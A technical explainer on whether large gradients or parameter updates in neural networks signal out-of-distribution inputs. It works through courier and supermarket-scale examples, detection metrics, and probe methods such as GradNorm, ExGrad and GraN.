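# Gradient spikes as a signal of unusual inputs to deployed neural networks

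## Gradients, online learning and out-of-distribution inputs

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets through repeated small corrections. Most networks stop changing once they go into use, but in online learning the system keeps updating the parameters as new data arrive. Each correction depends on the data behind it, so an input unlike anything in the training data might cause an unusually large correction, and an engineer monitoring the size of the corrections might notice the input. Researchers have mostly studied a related method, in which they calculate the correction for a test input and measure it without applying it.

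### From the loss to the update

Training measures error with a loss, a single number that compares the network's output with a target label, the answer the output should match. Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the target. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 if it is 0.01.

The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry records how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter the opposite way:

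new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small positive number that the engineer chooses. Suppose a courier firm predicts delivery time in minutes with a two-parameter model, *w* × distance + *b*, where *w* = 4 and *b* = 10. The loss is half the squared error. For a 3 km trip the model predicts 22 minutes, but the trip takes 24. The gradient is −6 for *w* (the error, −2, times the distance, 3) and −2 for *b*. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step moves *w* to 4.06 and *b* to 10.02, which raises the prediction for the same trip to 22.2 minutes.

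A gradient norm measures the size of the list as a single number. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, which is 8 here. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squares, about 6.3.

The firm then sends a van 30 km down a motorway, which it has never done before. The formula predicts 130 minutes, but the trip takes 55. The gradient is 2,250 for *w* and 75 for *b*, and its L2 norm is about 2,251, about 356 times the earlier figure. This is a gradient spike, a norm far above the recent or reference level for the same network and loss. A plain step at the same learning rate would take *w* to −18.5, and the formula would then predict minus 46 minutes for a 3 km delivery. To prevent such steps, working systems average gradients over a batch of inputs, often cap their size, and pass them through an optimizer, a rule that rescales the gradient before any parameter changes. The parameter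 update, which is the change made to the parameters, can therefore be much less extreme than the gradient.

The example is a favorable case for the idea, though, because the firm learned how long the trip really took and the formula happened to be badly wrong about it.

### Real updates and probe gradients

A learning system uses the gradient to update its parameters, but a researcher computes a probe gradient on a test input only to score that input, without updating the network.

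Most of the detection literature concerns probes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2024 survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues, classes gradient-based detectors as "post-hoc" methods, which leave a trained model's parameters unchanged. The survey also describes test-time adaptive methods, some of which update the model using unlabelled data encountered during deployment. These updates are meant to make detection more accurate, and the detectors do not use the size of the updates as a signal.

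GradNorm, a well-known probe from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), runs an input through a pre-trained classifier and compares the output probabilities with a uniform target, which gives every class the same probability. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the score is the norm of its gradient. Familiar inputs produce *larger* gradients than unfamiliar ones under this loss, so an alarm triggered by spikes would flag the wrong inputs. Because the uniform target is an artificial label, the method doesn't need the true one. *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020) used another artificial label, which marks every class as correct at once.

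A researcher running a probe has more control than a live system allows. She chooses the loss and the label, and scores inputs one at a time on the same unchanged network. A live system is limited to the loss it trains on, may have to wait for a label until a user clicks or a van arrives, and combines each input with many others before updating its parameters. Because those parameters keep changing, the normal size of the gradient can change too. A successful probe is therefore good evidence that a gradient carries information about an input, but only indirect evidence that someone monitoring real updates would see it.

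### Unusual inputs and drifting data

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution the model was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. For a supermarket scale that uses a camera to recognise fruit, an ordinary banana is ID and a glove left on the scale is OOD. The network has no class for gloves, so it may well classify the glove as an aubergine. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) notes that models can assign misleading confidence to kinds of samples that were absent from their training data, so a network's confidence may not reveal that an input is OOD.

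Much of the research defines out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs more narrowly. Lu and colleagues count a sample as OOD only when it belongs to none of the training categories. If bananas are a training category, a photo of a banana under purple light is still in-distribution, even if the training data had no such picture. Results on unseen categories may therefore not carry over to unusual images of familiar ones.

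Salehi and colleagues trace the notion of an anomaly to a 1969 definition, under which anomalies "appear to deviate markedly from other members of the sample in which it occurs". They point out that this leaves open how to measure deviation and how much of it counts as marked. For example, two pictures can be close pixel by pixel but far apart in a network's internal representation. A gradient norm is in effect another measure of deviation, and it also needs a threshold. An anomaly need not be OOD. A banana twice the usual length is anomalous, but if it came from the same plantations as the bananas in the training pictures, it is just a rare in-distribution example.

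Drift is a change in the stream of data over time, so a single input cannot show it. Covariate drift is a change in which inputs arrive. In summer, customers weigh more peaches and fewer oranges on the scale, but the correct label for each fruit stays the same. Concept drift is a change in how outputs depend on inputs. For example, the city closes a bridge, and a 3 km delivery that used to take 24 minutes now takes 40. The distance is not unusual, so only the recorded arrival times show that the old formula is now wrong.

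Factories face a similar problem when they change what they make. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. Each new configuration brings data the model has not seen, while older products stay in production and still need good predictions. Methods designed to learn new configurations without forgetting old ones cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning and online learning methods. A model in this setting therefore seems to need to retain what it has learned as it updates on new data.

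### AUROC and FPR95

A detector gives each input an anomaly score, and researchers usually report the detector's quality with two numbers. Suppose a test contains 20 in-distribution (ID) inputs, whose scores are the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and five out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, with scores of 10.5, 17.5, 19.5, 22.5 and 25.5.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a random ID input. The five OOD inputs and 20 ID inputs form 100 possible pairs. The OOD input with a score of 10.5 is more anomalous than ten of the ID inputs, the next two are more anomalous than 17 and 19, and the last two are more anomalous than all 20. The OOD input is therefore more anomalous in 86 of the pairs, which gives an AUROC of 86%, compared with 50% for guessing.

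FPR95 is the percentage of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Here, with a threshold score of 19, the detector accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs. It also accepts two of the five OOD inputs, those that scored 10.5 and 17.5, which gives an FPR95 of 40%.

FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", is the share of OOD inputs that the detector fails to flag. The convention treats "this input is normal" as the positive answer, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector missed, although most people would take the term to mean a false alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags, which the tester fixes at 5% in advance.

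AUROC and FPR95 can give different impressions of the same detector. Lu and colleagues collect results for methods that work with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a test with ImageNet photographs as the ID data and four other image collections as the OOD data. MCM, one of the simpler methods, has an average AUROC of 90.8%, which seems high, but its FPR95 of 43.9% means that more than four in ten OOD images pass as normal. The two figures can also rank detectors in opposite orders. AdaNeg has a better AUROC than CSP (96.7% against 95.8%) but a worse FPR95 (18.9% against 17.5%). Neither figure depends on how common OOD inputs are, so neither measures what share of alarms in daily use would be genuine.

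### How far deployed systems learn in 2026

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, products and advertisements a user sees, come closest to continuous learning at scale. *Inherit4Rec* (2026) describes the usual cycle. In each time window, the system applies one update to its current checkpoint (the parameters and the optimizer's stored statistics), using a batch of new interactions such as clicks and purchases, to produce the next checkpoint. *Rec-Distill* (2026) reports that industrial recommendation and advertising models generally go through batch training before this streaming phase. *TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company whose live-stream advertising system serves more than 400 million people a day. The model trains continually on small batches of live data, and the platform periodically copies the new parameters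 to the machines that answer requests.

That last step matters because the network that learns and the network that serves users are usually separate copies. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, measured the effect at ByteDance. More than 10% of the parameters in the model's embedding tables, which hold a list of numbers for each user and item, changed within ten minutes. Accuracy fell quickly when the serving copy went without updates and recovered sharply once it got them. But moving a tenth of a 200-terabyte table over an ordinary data-centre network takes more than 26 minutes, so engineers have tried sending only the 5 to 10% of changes with the largest gradients. Yu and colleagues object that this leaves out important changes with small gradients, such as those reflecting emerging trends. They propose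 training small add-on matrices directly on the serving machines instead. Their objection suggests that looking for large gradients could also miss some new kinds of input.

Some recommenders are updated more slowly. *TGR* (2026) describes a deployed one whose operators refresh stored user data daily but retrain and republish the model less often, for instance weekly.

Large language models mostly do not learn during use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from January, says that developers normally train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, and that conversations with users leave its parameters unchanged. A chatbot that recalls a user's name has looked it up in stored text. The post judged that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models, and later sources give little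 reason to revise that judgement. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, from the ICML conference of 2026, still calls language models "mostly static artifacts" in deployment. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a November study of users' votes between chatbots, distinguishes the dated, pinned versions that OpenAI and Anthropic offered from undated names that moved to newer models. Someone using an undated name may find that the model has changed overnight because the vendor replaced it with another.

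One reason for the caution is that test results apply to the particular weights that were tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning in deployment is the loss of certification, since every benchmark report, red-team review and outside sign-off refers to one specific set of stored weights.

The code editor Cursor has gone further than most products in training its models on live use. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, covers Tab, a code-completion model that handles over 400 million requests a day. Tab learns from whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions, and it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, its larger coding model, in March 2026 according to Daily Dose of Data Science. *Improving Composer through real-time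 RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions, and the company runs its test suites before releasing the result. The updates need large batches because the signal is noisy, and one strange request among so many would be hard to make out in the combined gradient. An ordinary chatbot isn't updated this way, so anyone who wants a gradient has to compute one as a probe.

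Systems that update on single inputs remain largely experimental. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes Google's Titans architecture, which attaches a small memory module to a frozen core model. The module changes its own weights in real time when it receives unexpected input. In robotics, NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) reports on a world model, a network that predicts how its surroundings will behave. During planning, this model responds when the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected.

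## What must hold for an unusual input to cause a large update

Researchers who expect unusual inputs to cause large updates usually reason from the features a network has learned, which are patterns it can detect, such as a curve or a corner. In *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Lee and AlRegib note that gradient descent makes larger updates when predictions are further from the correct labels. They infer that a model that needs a large update "has not learned enough features" to represent the input, or has not connected its features to the right classes. A fully trained network should need little correction on familiar inputs, so a large gradient should indicate missing features.

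*Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two networks of the same design. The first trains on handwritten 0s and 6s and learns curves and junctions. The second also trains on 7s, so it learns straight lines and corners too. Neither has a class for the digit 1. The second network can represent a 1 with its straight-line feature, but the first can only approximate it from curves and junctions, so it would have to change more.

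On this account, networks trained on more varied data should show a smaller difference in gradient size between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Lee and colleagues found this pattern using probe gradients computed with a label that marks every class as correct. Out-of-distribution images produced larger gradients than in-distribution images, and the difference was largest for a network trained on handwritten digits and smaller for networks trained on photographs. The result fits the theory but suggests that the signal is weakest in broadly trained networks. Lee and colleagues' formal argument also assumes that learned features are independent of one another and combine linearly, which may not be true of real networks.

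*How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) named this reasoning the feature-extraction hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, most of a deep network extracts features, and in a well-trained network that part should already work well on in-distribution data, so an input must be novel if the network needs a large change to learn it and its label. Igoe and colleagues stated the hypothesis to challenge it, and based on their experiments they rejected it as an explanation of why gradient-based detectors work.

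Lee and AlRegib never apply the updates they describe. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) also work with probes, but they expect an actual optimizer step on an OOD input to change a network's parameters a lot. They compare such an input to an outlier in linear regression, which pulls the fitted line towards itself more than other points do.

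The memory module in Google's *Titans* architecture (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) measures how surprising an input is by its gradient, on the view that a larger gradient means an input less like past data. *ATLAS* (2025) and *Mela* (2026) build on the same idea. These systems use surprise to decide what to store, rather than to raise alarms that people must act on, so their good results on language modelling don't show that large updates pick out OOD inputs.

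### Five assumptions

An engineer who wants to detect unusual inputs from large updates relies on five assumptions:

1. The system can compute a meaningful loss while it is in use.
2. Unusual inputs raise that loss.
3. A raised loss gives a large gradient.
4. A large gradient gives a large parameter update.
5. Little else produces large updates.

If assumptions 1 to 4 hold, an unusual input causes a large update. Assumption 5 lets the engineer infer from a large update that the input was unusual.

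### Unusual inputs and the loss

The courier firm can wait to get the true label from its van, but the supermarket scale may never receive a correct label for the glove it weighed. A system without the true label needs either a substitute label or a training task that works without labels, such as that of the *Titans* memory module, which learns associations within the input itself.

A substitute label changes what the loss measures. Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018), in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, use the network's predicted class as the label. They interpret a large probe gradient as "re-learning-stress", a sign that the network would need major changes if its prediction were true. But if the scale classifies the glove as an aubergine with a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01 and the gradient will usually be small too.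 *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) explains that with GradNorm's uniform target, in-distribution inputs give larger gradients than out-of-distribution inputs because their predictions are more peaked.

The gradient also does not always grow as inputs get stranger. Oberdiek and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and used the L2 norm of the gradient to separate correctly classified digits from other images, treating larger norms as more anomalous. Random noise depicts nothing, yet the AUROC for it was 91.1%, compared with 98.3% for shrunken grey photographs.

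Even with the true label, a strange input may not produce an extreme loss. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found, across eight datasets and three loss functions, that predictions tended to drift towards a constant as inputs moved away from the training data. The constant was roughly the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that answer is 10% for each class, and the loss is about 2.3 whichever class is correct. This is far above the loss of 0.1 for a good prediction, but only half the loss of 4.6 for giving the true class a probability of 1%. An ordinary image that the network gets badly wrong can therefore have a higher loss than a very strange one. The courier's formula extrapolates in a straight line, to 130 minutes, rather than drifting towards a constant.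 Kang and colleagues also found cases where neural networks did not drift this way, including on adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to mislead the network.

In generative models, unusual inputs can even have a lower loss than familiar ones. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the input, so it needs no label. Dauncey's blog post *Per-Sample Gradients Show What Your Generative Model Knows* describes models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Their loss is about 10,000 bits on CIFAR-10 images but only about 7,000 on photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data.

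The post uses a coin that lands heads 60% of the time to explain how this can happen. Almost every sequence of 10,000 flips contains between 5,800 and 6,200 heads and has a loss of about 9,700 bits. The single most likely sequence, all heads, has a loss of about 7,400 bits but practically never occurs. Image models similarly tend to give high probabilities to smooth, simple pictures, whether or not the training data contained anything like them.

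Gradients can help identify unusual inputs even when the loss does not. Dauncey and colleagues found that gradient norms within individual layers of generative models were generally larger for OOD data, although the loss was often lower. Lee and AlRegib reported that gradient norms separated familiar from unfamiliar datasets whose loss values overlapped. Both results come from probes, and they suggest that a high loss is not the only cause of a large gradient.

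### The loss, the gradient and the update

*Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) argued that the most common loss functions rank examples in the same order as their gradient norms do. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018) measured this relationship in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and at intervals computed separate gradients for 1,024 images. The loss tracked the gradient norm only where gradients were very small, and it predicted the size of larger gradients poorly.

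The gradient norm for a layer is at most the product of three quantities: the size of the activations entering the layer, how strongly later layers pass the error back, and the size of the error at the output. With a cross-entropy loss, the output error levels off as the loss climbs. If the probability of the true class falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but the error for that class only rises from 0.99 to 0.9999.

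Katharopoulos and Fleuret found that the output error alone predicted the gradient norm almost perfectly, but they tested this on images from the network's training dataset, and activations may matter more for unusual inputs. Kang and colleagues found that activations in the later layers shrank as inputs became more unusual, which would make the gradients there smaller. The courier's motorway trip instead made the gradient larger, because the error was multiplied by a distance ten times the usual one.

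A large gradient may also fail to produce a large update. In one experiment, Katharopoulos and Fleuret had to cap every gradient norm at 1 to keep training stable. The same cap would reduce both the courier's ordinary gradient of 6.3 and its motorway gradient of 2,251 to 1, so plain gradient descent would move the parameters equally far for both trips.

In the *Titans* memory module, the size of an update also depends on earlier inputs. Each update combines the current gradient with a share of the previous update, weighting each according to the input. An unremarkable word can therefore cause a large update if it follows a surprising passage. Behrouz and colleagues included the previous update because the gradient can become extremely small after several surprising inputs, even though the text that follows still matters. An alarm on a system that keeps learning would have the same problem.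 If the scale learned from every glove, the hundredth might cause no spike, even though the alarm should still detect it.

### Other causes of large updates

Wrong labels are a well-documented source of large gradients. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021) added 10% random label noise to three image datasets and found that the examples with the highest loss were overwhelmingly mislabelled. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, report the same for examples selected by gradient norm. These experiments concern training, but deployed systems also collect wrong labels. If a courier types 240 minutes instead of 24, the ordinary 3 km trip produces a gradient norm of about 689, more than 100 times its usual value.

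Mindermann and colleagues propose a way to avoid mislabelled examples when choosing training data. They train a second model on separate, held-out data and subtract its loss on each example from the main model's loss. Both models have a high loss on a mislabelled example, so the difference is small. On a million clothing photographs from the web, training on the examples with the largest differences took 18 times fewer steps than training on a random selection.

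But the same subtraction would cause an alarm to miss many unusual inputs. The held-out data contain few examples like an outlier, so the second model also has a high loss on it, and the difference is again small. Mindermann and colleagues want a small difference for outliers because learning from them does little to improve predictions on typical data, whereas an engineer trying to detect outliers wants a large one.

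Large updates are also a less reliable sign of unusual inputs when the model fits poorly, because it then has much to correct on ordinary inputs. Katharopoulos and Fleuret note that at the start of training every example has a gradient of roughly the same size. Dauncey and colleagues found that their method performed poorly on a generative model that produced poor images. Concept drift can also make a well-fitted model fit poorly, as happened to the courier's model on ordinary 3 km trips after the bridge closed.

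### Learnable structure and noise

Dauncey's post defines novelty as "unlearned, but learnable, structure", which is meant to separate inputs worth learning from inputs that are merely improbable. A driver who sees a skateboarder for the first time can learn what skateboarders look like and how they move. The driver also passes clouds whose exact shapes have never occurred before, but a cloud's shape contains almost nothing that would help to predict the next one. Dauncey therefore expects small gradients both for structure that a model has already learned and for structure that can't be learned.

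When a model already matches the distribution of the data, the average gradient over a large enough batch approaches zero. Individual samples can still produce large gradients, but these cancel out in the average.

Dauncey and colleagues use a statistical result that shows how large a gradient to expect from an ordinary input. If the gradient is rescaled by how much it normally varies, its squared size follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom, and therefore mean, equal the number of parameters in the model. One of their image models has about 44 million parameters, so the expected value for an ordinary image is about 44 million. A single cloud can likewise produce a substantial gradient even when there is nothing to learn from its shape.

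Individual gradients become small when a model predicts each outcome almost exactly. An image classifier can come close, because most photographs of bananas have one clear label. Delivery times, clicks and the next word in a sentence are much less predictable, so a model of them will keep producing sizeable gradients however well it is trained.

### Distance, noise and error in one number

A simpler version of the courier's model shows how these effects combine. It predicts the time for a trip of *x* km as *θx*, where *θ* is its only parameter. Actual times *y* vary randomly around the true average, with a standard deviation of one minute. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is:

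gradient = (*θx* − *y*) × *x*

If *θ* is exactly right, the difference between the predicted and actual time is pure noise, and the gradient is that noise multiplied by *x*. The gradient averages zero at every distance, but its typical size is 1 for a 1 km trip and 5 for a 5 km trip. If the firm normally makes 1 km trips, an unusual 5 km trip therefore tends to give a larger gradient, even though *θ* needs no correction. If a trip takes exactly as long as predicted, the gradient is zero at any distance.

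This makes the detector mediocre even in a favorable case. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a threshold of 1.96 accepts 95% of the 1 km trips. About 30% of the 5 km trips also fall below it, so the FPR95 is about 30%.

If *θ* is too high by 0.2, the error adds 0.2 × *x*² to the gradient, which is 0.2 at 1 km and 5 at 5 km. Over many 5 km trips the noise cancels and leaves an average gradient of 5, which is the learnable part in Dauncey's sense. On a single trip, a gradient of size 5 has several possible explanations. If the model is perfect, the cause could be a 5 km trip that ran one minute late, which is routine, or a 1 km trip that ran five minutes late, which is a freak event. The cause could also be the model's error, on a 5 km trip that took exactly the true average time. The gradient norm combines distance, noise and error in one number, so the engineer cannot tell from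 the norm alone which of them made it large.

She could correct for distance by dividing each gradient by *x*. With a perfect model, this leaves only the noise, which is the same for short and long trips, so the 5 km trips no longer stand out. They had stood out only because of their distance, which she could have read directly from the input.

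## How the target label sets the size of the gradient

In the courier's model, the gradient is an error multiplied by a distance. In the last layer of a classifier, the gradient is an error multiplied by the feature vector, the list of activations that enters the layer. The error is the gap between the network's prediction and the target label, so changing the label changes the gradient even when the input and the network stay the same. Depending on the label, unusual inputs can give larger or smaller gradients than familiar ones.

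### The last-layer gradient

A classifier's last layer holds a matrix of weights, *W*, with one row per class. Each row times the feature vector *h* gives one number for its class, the logit *z*. The softmax function turns the logits into predicted probabilities *p* that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The target *t* is also a list with one entry per class, and its entries add up to 1 as well. The cross-entropy loss is then:

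loss = −Σₖ *t*ₖ log *p*ₖ = log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ) − Σₖ *t*ₖ*z*ₖ

If the logit *z*ₖ goes up slightly, the first term on the right rises at the rate *p*ₖ and the second at the rate *t*ₖ, so the loss changes at the rate *p*ₖ − *t*ₖ. The weight in row *k* and column *i* affects the loss only through *z*ₖ, which it changes at the rate *h*ᵢ. Its gradient is therefore (*p*ₖ − *t*ₖ)*h*ᵢ, and the gradient for the whole matrix is:

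gradient = (*p* − *t*)*h*ᵀ

Here *h*ᵀ is the feature vector laid out as a row. The matrix contains every class error times every feature, so its L1 norm splits into two factors:

‖gradient‖₁ = ‖*h*‖₁ × ‖*p* − *t*‖₁

The L2 norm splits in the same way, into two L2 norms. (Most layers also add a bias to each logit. The gradient for the biases is just *p* − *t*, and the formula leaves it out.)

The label has no effect on the feature norm ‖*h*‖₁. It acts only through the distance between prediction and target, which takes a simple form for three common targets:

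- **True label.** The target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, and the distance is 2(1 − *p*ₜᵣᵤₑ). The missing probability counts twice, once for the correct class that lacks it and once for the other classes that have it.
- **Predicted label.** The distance is 2(1 − *p*ₘₐₓ), where *p*ₘₐₓ is the highest predicted probability. It is close to zero for any confident prediction, right or wrong.
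- **Uniform target.** With *C* classes, the distance is Σₖ |*p*ₖ − 1/*C*|. It is zero if the network gives every class the same probability, and it grows as the prediction becomes more peaked.

If only the top class has a probability above 1/*C*, the distances to the predicted label and to the uniform target always add up to 2(1 − 1/*C*), so raising one lowers the other by the same amount.

### Three classes on the supermarket scale

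Suppose the supermarket scale has only three classes, aubergine, banana and orange, and lists their probabilities in that order. It weighs an ordinary aubergine, a glove, and a banana under purple light. It assigns a high probability to the banana being an aubergine. The training pictures contained nothing like the glove or the purple-lit banana, so both are out-of-distribution in the broad sense.

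| Input | Feature norm | Prediction | Gradient norm, predicted label | Gradient norm, uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary aubergine | 10 | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.4 | 12.9 |
| Glove | 6 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Banana under purple light | 6 | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.24 | 7.8 |

The glove's gradient is 15 times the aubergine's when the target is the predicted label, but less than a sixth of the aubergine's when the target is uniform. An alarm for large gradients would therefore catch the glove if it used the predicted label, but would flag ordinary aubergines if it used the uniform target.

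Differences in feature norm make detection easier with the uniform target than with the predicted label. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* notes that feature vectors typically lie further from their average for in-distribution inputs than for OOD ones. If OOD inputs also have smaller feature norms, as in the example, their gradients are smaller under every label. This helps a detector that looks for small gradients and hurts one that looks for large ones. The purple banana and the aubergine have identical predictions, so their gradients differ only because of the feature norm. Under the uniform target, the banana's smaller feature norm gives it a gradient of 7.8, against 12.9 for the aubergine. Under the predicted label, the banana has the smallest gradient of the three inputs, so an alarm for large gradients would rank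 it as the most normal.

When a live system receives the true label, the gradient can be much larger. If the customer corrects the scale and enters "banana", the gradient norm for the purple banana jumps from 0.24 to 11.9. But if a customer mistakenly enters "banana" for an ordinary aubergine, the norm is 19.8, because the error is equally large and the feature norm is larger. The glove has no true label for the system to receive.

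An engineer could also estimate the size of the true-label gradient before the label arrives. Igoe and colleagues proposed a probe, ExGrad, that computes the gradient norm for every possible label and averages them, weighting each norm by the probability the network gives that label. In the last layer this average is 2‖*h*‖₁ × Σₖ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ), which is 0.8 for the aubergine, 7.4 for the glove and 0.5 for the purple banana. If the network's probabilities are accurate, this average is the expected norm of the true-label gradient. The probabilities for the banana are badly wrong, so the actual norm, 11.9, is about 25 times the estimate.

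If the engineer instead gives each label equal weight, the average is 2(1 − 1/*C*) × ‖*h*‖₁ whatever the network predicts, so the score depends only on the feature norm.

### GradNorm and the uniform target

Huang, Geng and Li introduced GradNorm in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. GradNorm uses a Kullback-Leibler loss that differs from cross-entropy with a uniform target only by a constant, so the last-layer gradient is again (*p* − *t*)*h*ᵀ. It flags an input when the L1 norm of this gradient is small.

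Huang and colleagues tested the probe on a frozen image classifier trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Their OOD images were photographs of plants and animals, two collections of scenes, and a collection of textures, all from categories that ImageNet lacks. The probe had an average FPR95 of 54.70% and an AUROC of 86.3%. The best rival method was the energy score, which uses only the logits and had an FPR95 of 71.03% and an AUROC of 82.7%. The probe was a large improvement in 2021, although more than half of the OOD images still passed as normal.

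Those figures come from the last layer's gradient alone. When Huang and colleagues used the gradient for all parameters, the FPR95 rose to 69.35% and the AUROC fell to 81.1%, slightly below the energy score's. The earliest block of layers did worse, with an FPR95 of 73.5%. A system that keeps learning may well update all its layers, and monitoring the size of the whole gradient would then lose most of GradNorm's advantage, even with GradNorm's loss. Igoe and colleagues argue that the detector does not need backpropagation, because the last-layer norm is a product of two known quantities.

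The choice of norm mattered as much as the choice of layer. Replacing the L1 norm with the L2 norm raised the average FPR95 to 76.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the L1 norm works better because it weights all entries equally, while higher-order norms emphasise the largest ones. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes splits its prediction evenly between ten breeds of dog. The L1 distance from the uniform target is 1.98, almost the same as the 1.998 for a prediction that is certain of one breed. The L2 distances are 0.31 and 1.00 respectively. The L1 norm therefore scores a photograph of a dog of uncertain breed as familiar, which is usually right, while the L2 norm scores it as much less familiar.

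GradNorm also became less accurate in larger networks. Its FPR95 rose from 55.8% to 66.2% when Huang and colleagues tripled the layers' width. They suggest that having too many parameters makes the gradients of familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to tell apart.

### The predicted label

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the predicted label as the target. The direction reversed, as the formula implies, and in-distribution images gave smaller gradients than OOD images. But the two groups overlapped heavily. On one of the scene collections, the FPR95 rose 48.35 percentage points from its value with the uniform target to about 95%, which is what random guessing would give.

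This may be because an unusual image, like the purple banana, can get a confident but wrong prediction and therefore a tiny gradient, while many ordinary images get less confident predictions and larger gradients.

*Efficient detection of adversarial, out-of-distribution and other misclassified samples* (Lust and Condurache, 2021) introduces a probe, GraN, that avoids this problem. GraN takes the predicted label from the original image but computes the loss on a slightly blurred copy. If the network still predicts that label confidently after blurring, the gradient is small. But if blurring the picture of the purple banana changes the prediction to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the target is still "aubergine", and with the same feature norm the gradient norm is 9.6 instead of 0.24. Larger gradients therefore indicate inputs that the network has probably misclassified, including OOD inputs.

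GraN had an average AUROC of 98.7% on OOD images. It computes an L1 norm for each layer and combines these norms with a logistic regression, rather than applying a threshold to a single norm. Lust and Condurache trained the regression separately for each pair of ID and OOD datasets, so the detector had already learned from images of the same kind as the OOD images in its test. An engineer can't train it this way for an unknown kind of input, because there are no examples to train on.

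### Confounding labels

In *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Lee and AlRegib use a confounding label, which marks several classes as correct, or none, instead of exactly one. No label in the training data looks like this, so even a familiar input requires some change to the model, to connect existing features to the new label. Lee and AlRegib expect OOD inputs to give larger gradients because the model must also learn the features it is missing. This is the opposite of the pattern GradNorm relies on.

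In their experiments, Lee and AlRegib mark every class as correct, and their loss is binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

loss = −(1/*C*) Σₖ [*t*ₖ log *q*ₖ + (1 − *t*ₖ) log(1 − *q*ₖ)]

They compute this loss from the logits. In the usual version of that calculation, *q*ₖ is the sigmoid of the logit, 1/(1 + exp(−*z*ₖ)), which gives each class its own probability between 0 and 1. These probabilities need not add up to 1. With a label of all ones, the second half of the sum disappears, and the gradient for each logit is:

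(*q*ₖ − 1)/*C*

The L1 norm in the last layer is then ‖*h*‖₁ × (1/*C*) Σₖ (1 − *q*ₖ).

With softmax, the errors *p* − *t* add up to zero, so a step raises some logits and lowers others. Here every error is negative, so a step raises every logit. Unlike the softmax probabilities, the sigmoids also depend on the overall level of the logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes them all.

As a result, with the all-ones label, either a familiar or an unusual input can have the larger gradient in the last layer. If the scale's logits average zero for each input, the gradient norm is 5.6 for the aubergine and 3.0 for the glove, so the familiar input has the larger gradient. Lowering all the glove's logits by 5 leaves its softmax prediction unchanged but raises its norm to 6.0, so the glove then has the larger gradient. Ordinary softmax training does not determine the average level of the logits,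 because shifting them all equally leaves the loss unchanged.

Support for Lee and AlRegib's expectation therefore has to come from experiments and from what happens in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues found the larger OOD gradients in convolutional layers, where the last-layer formula does not apply.

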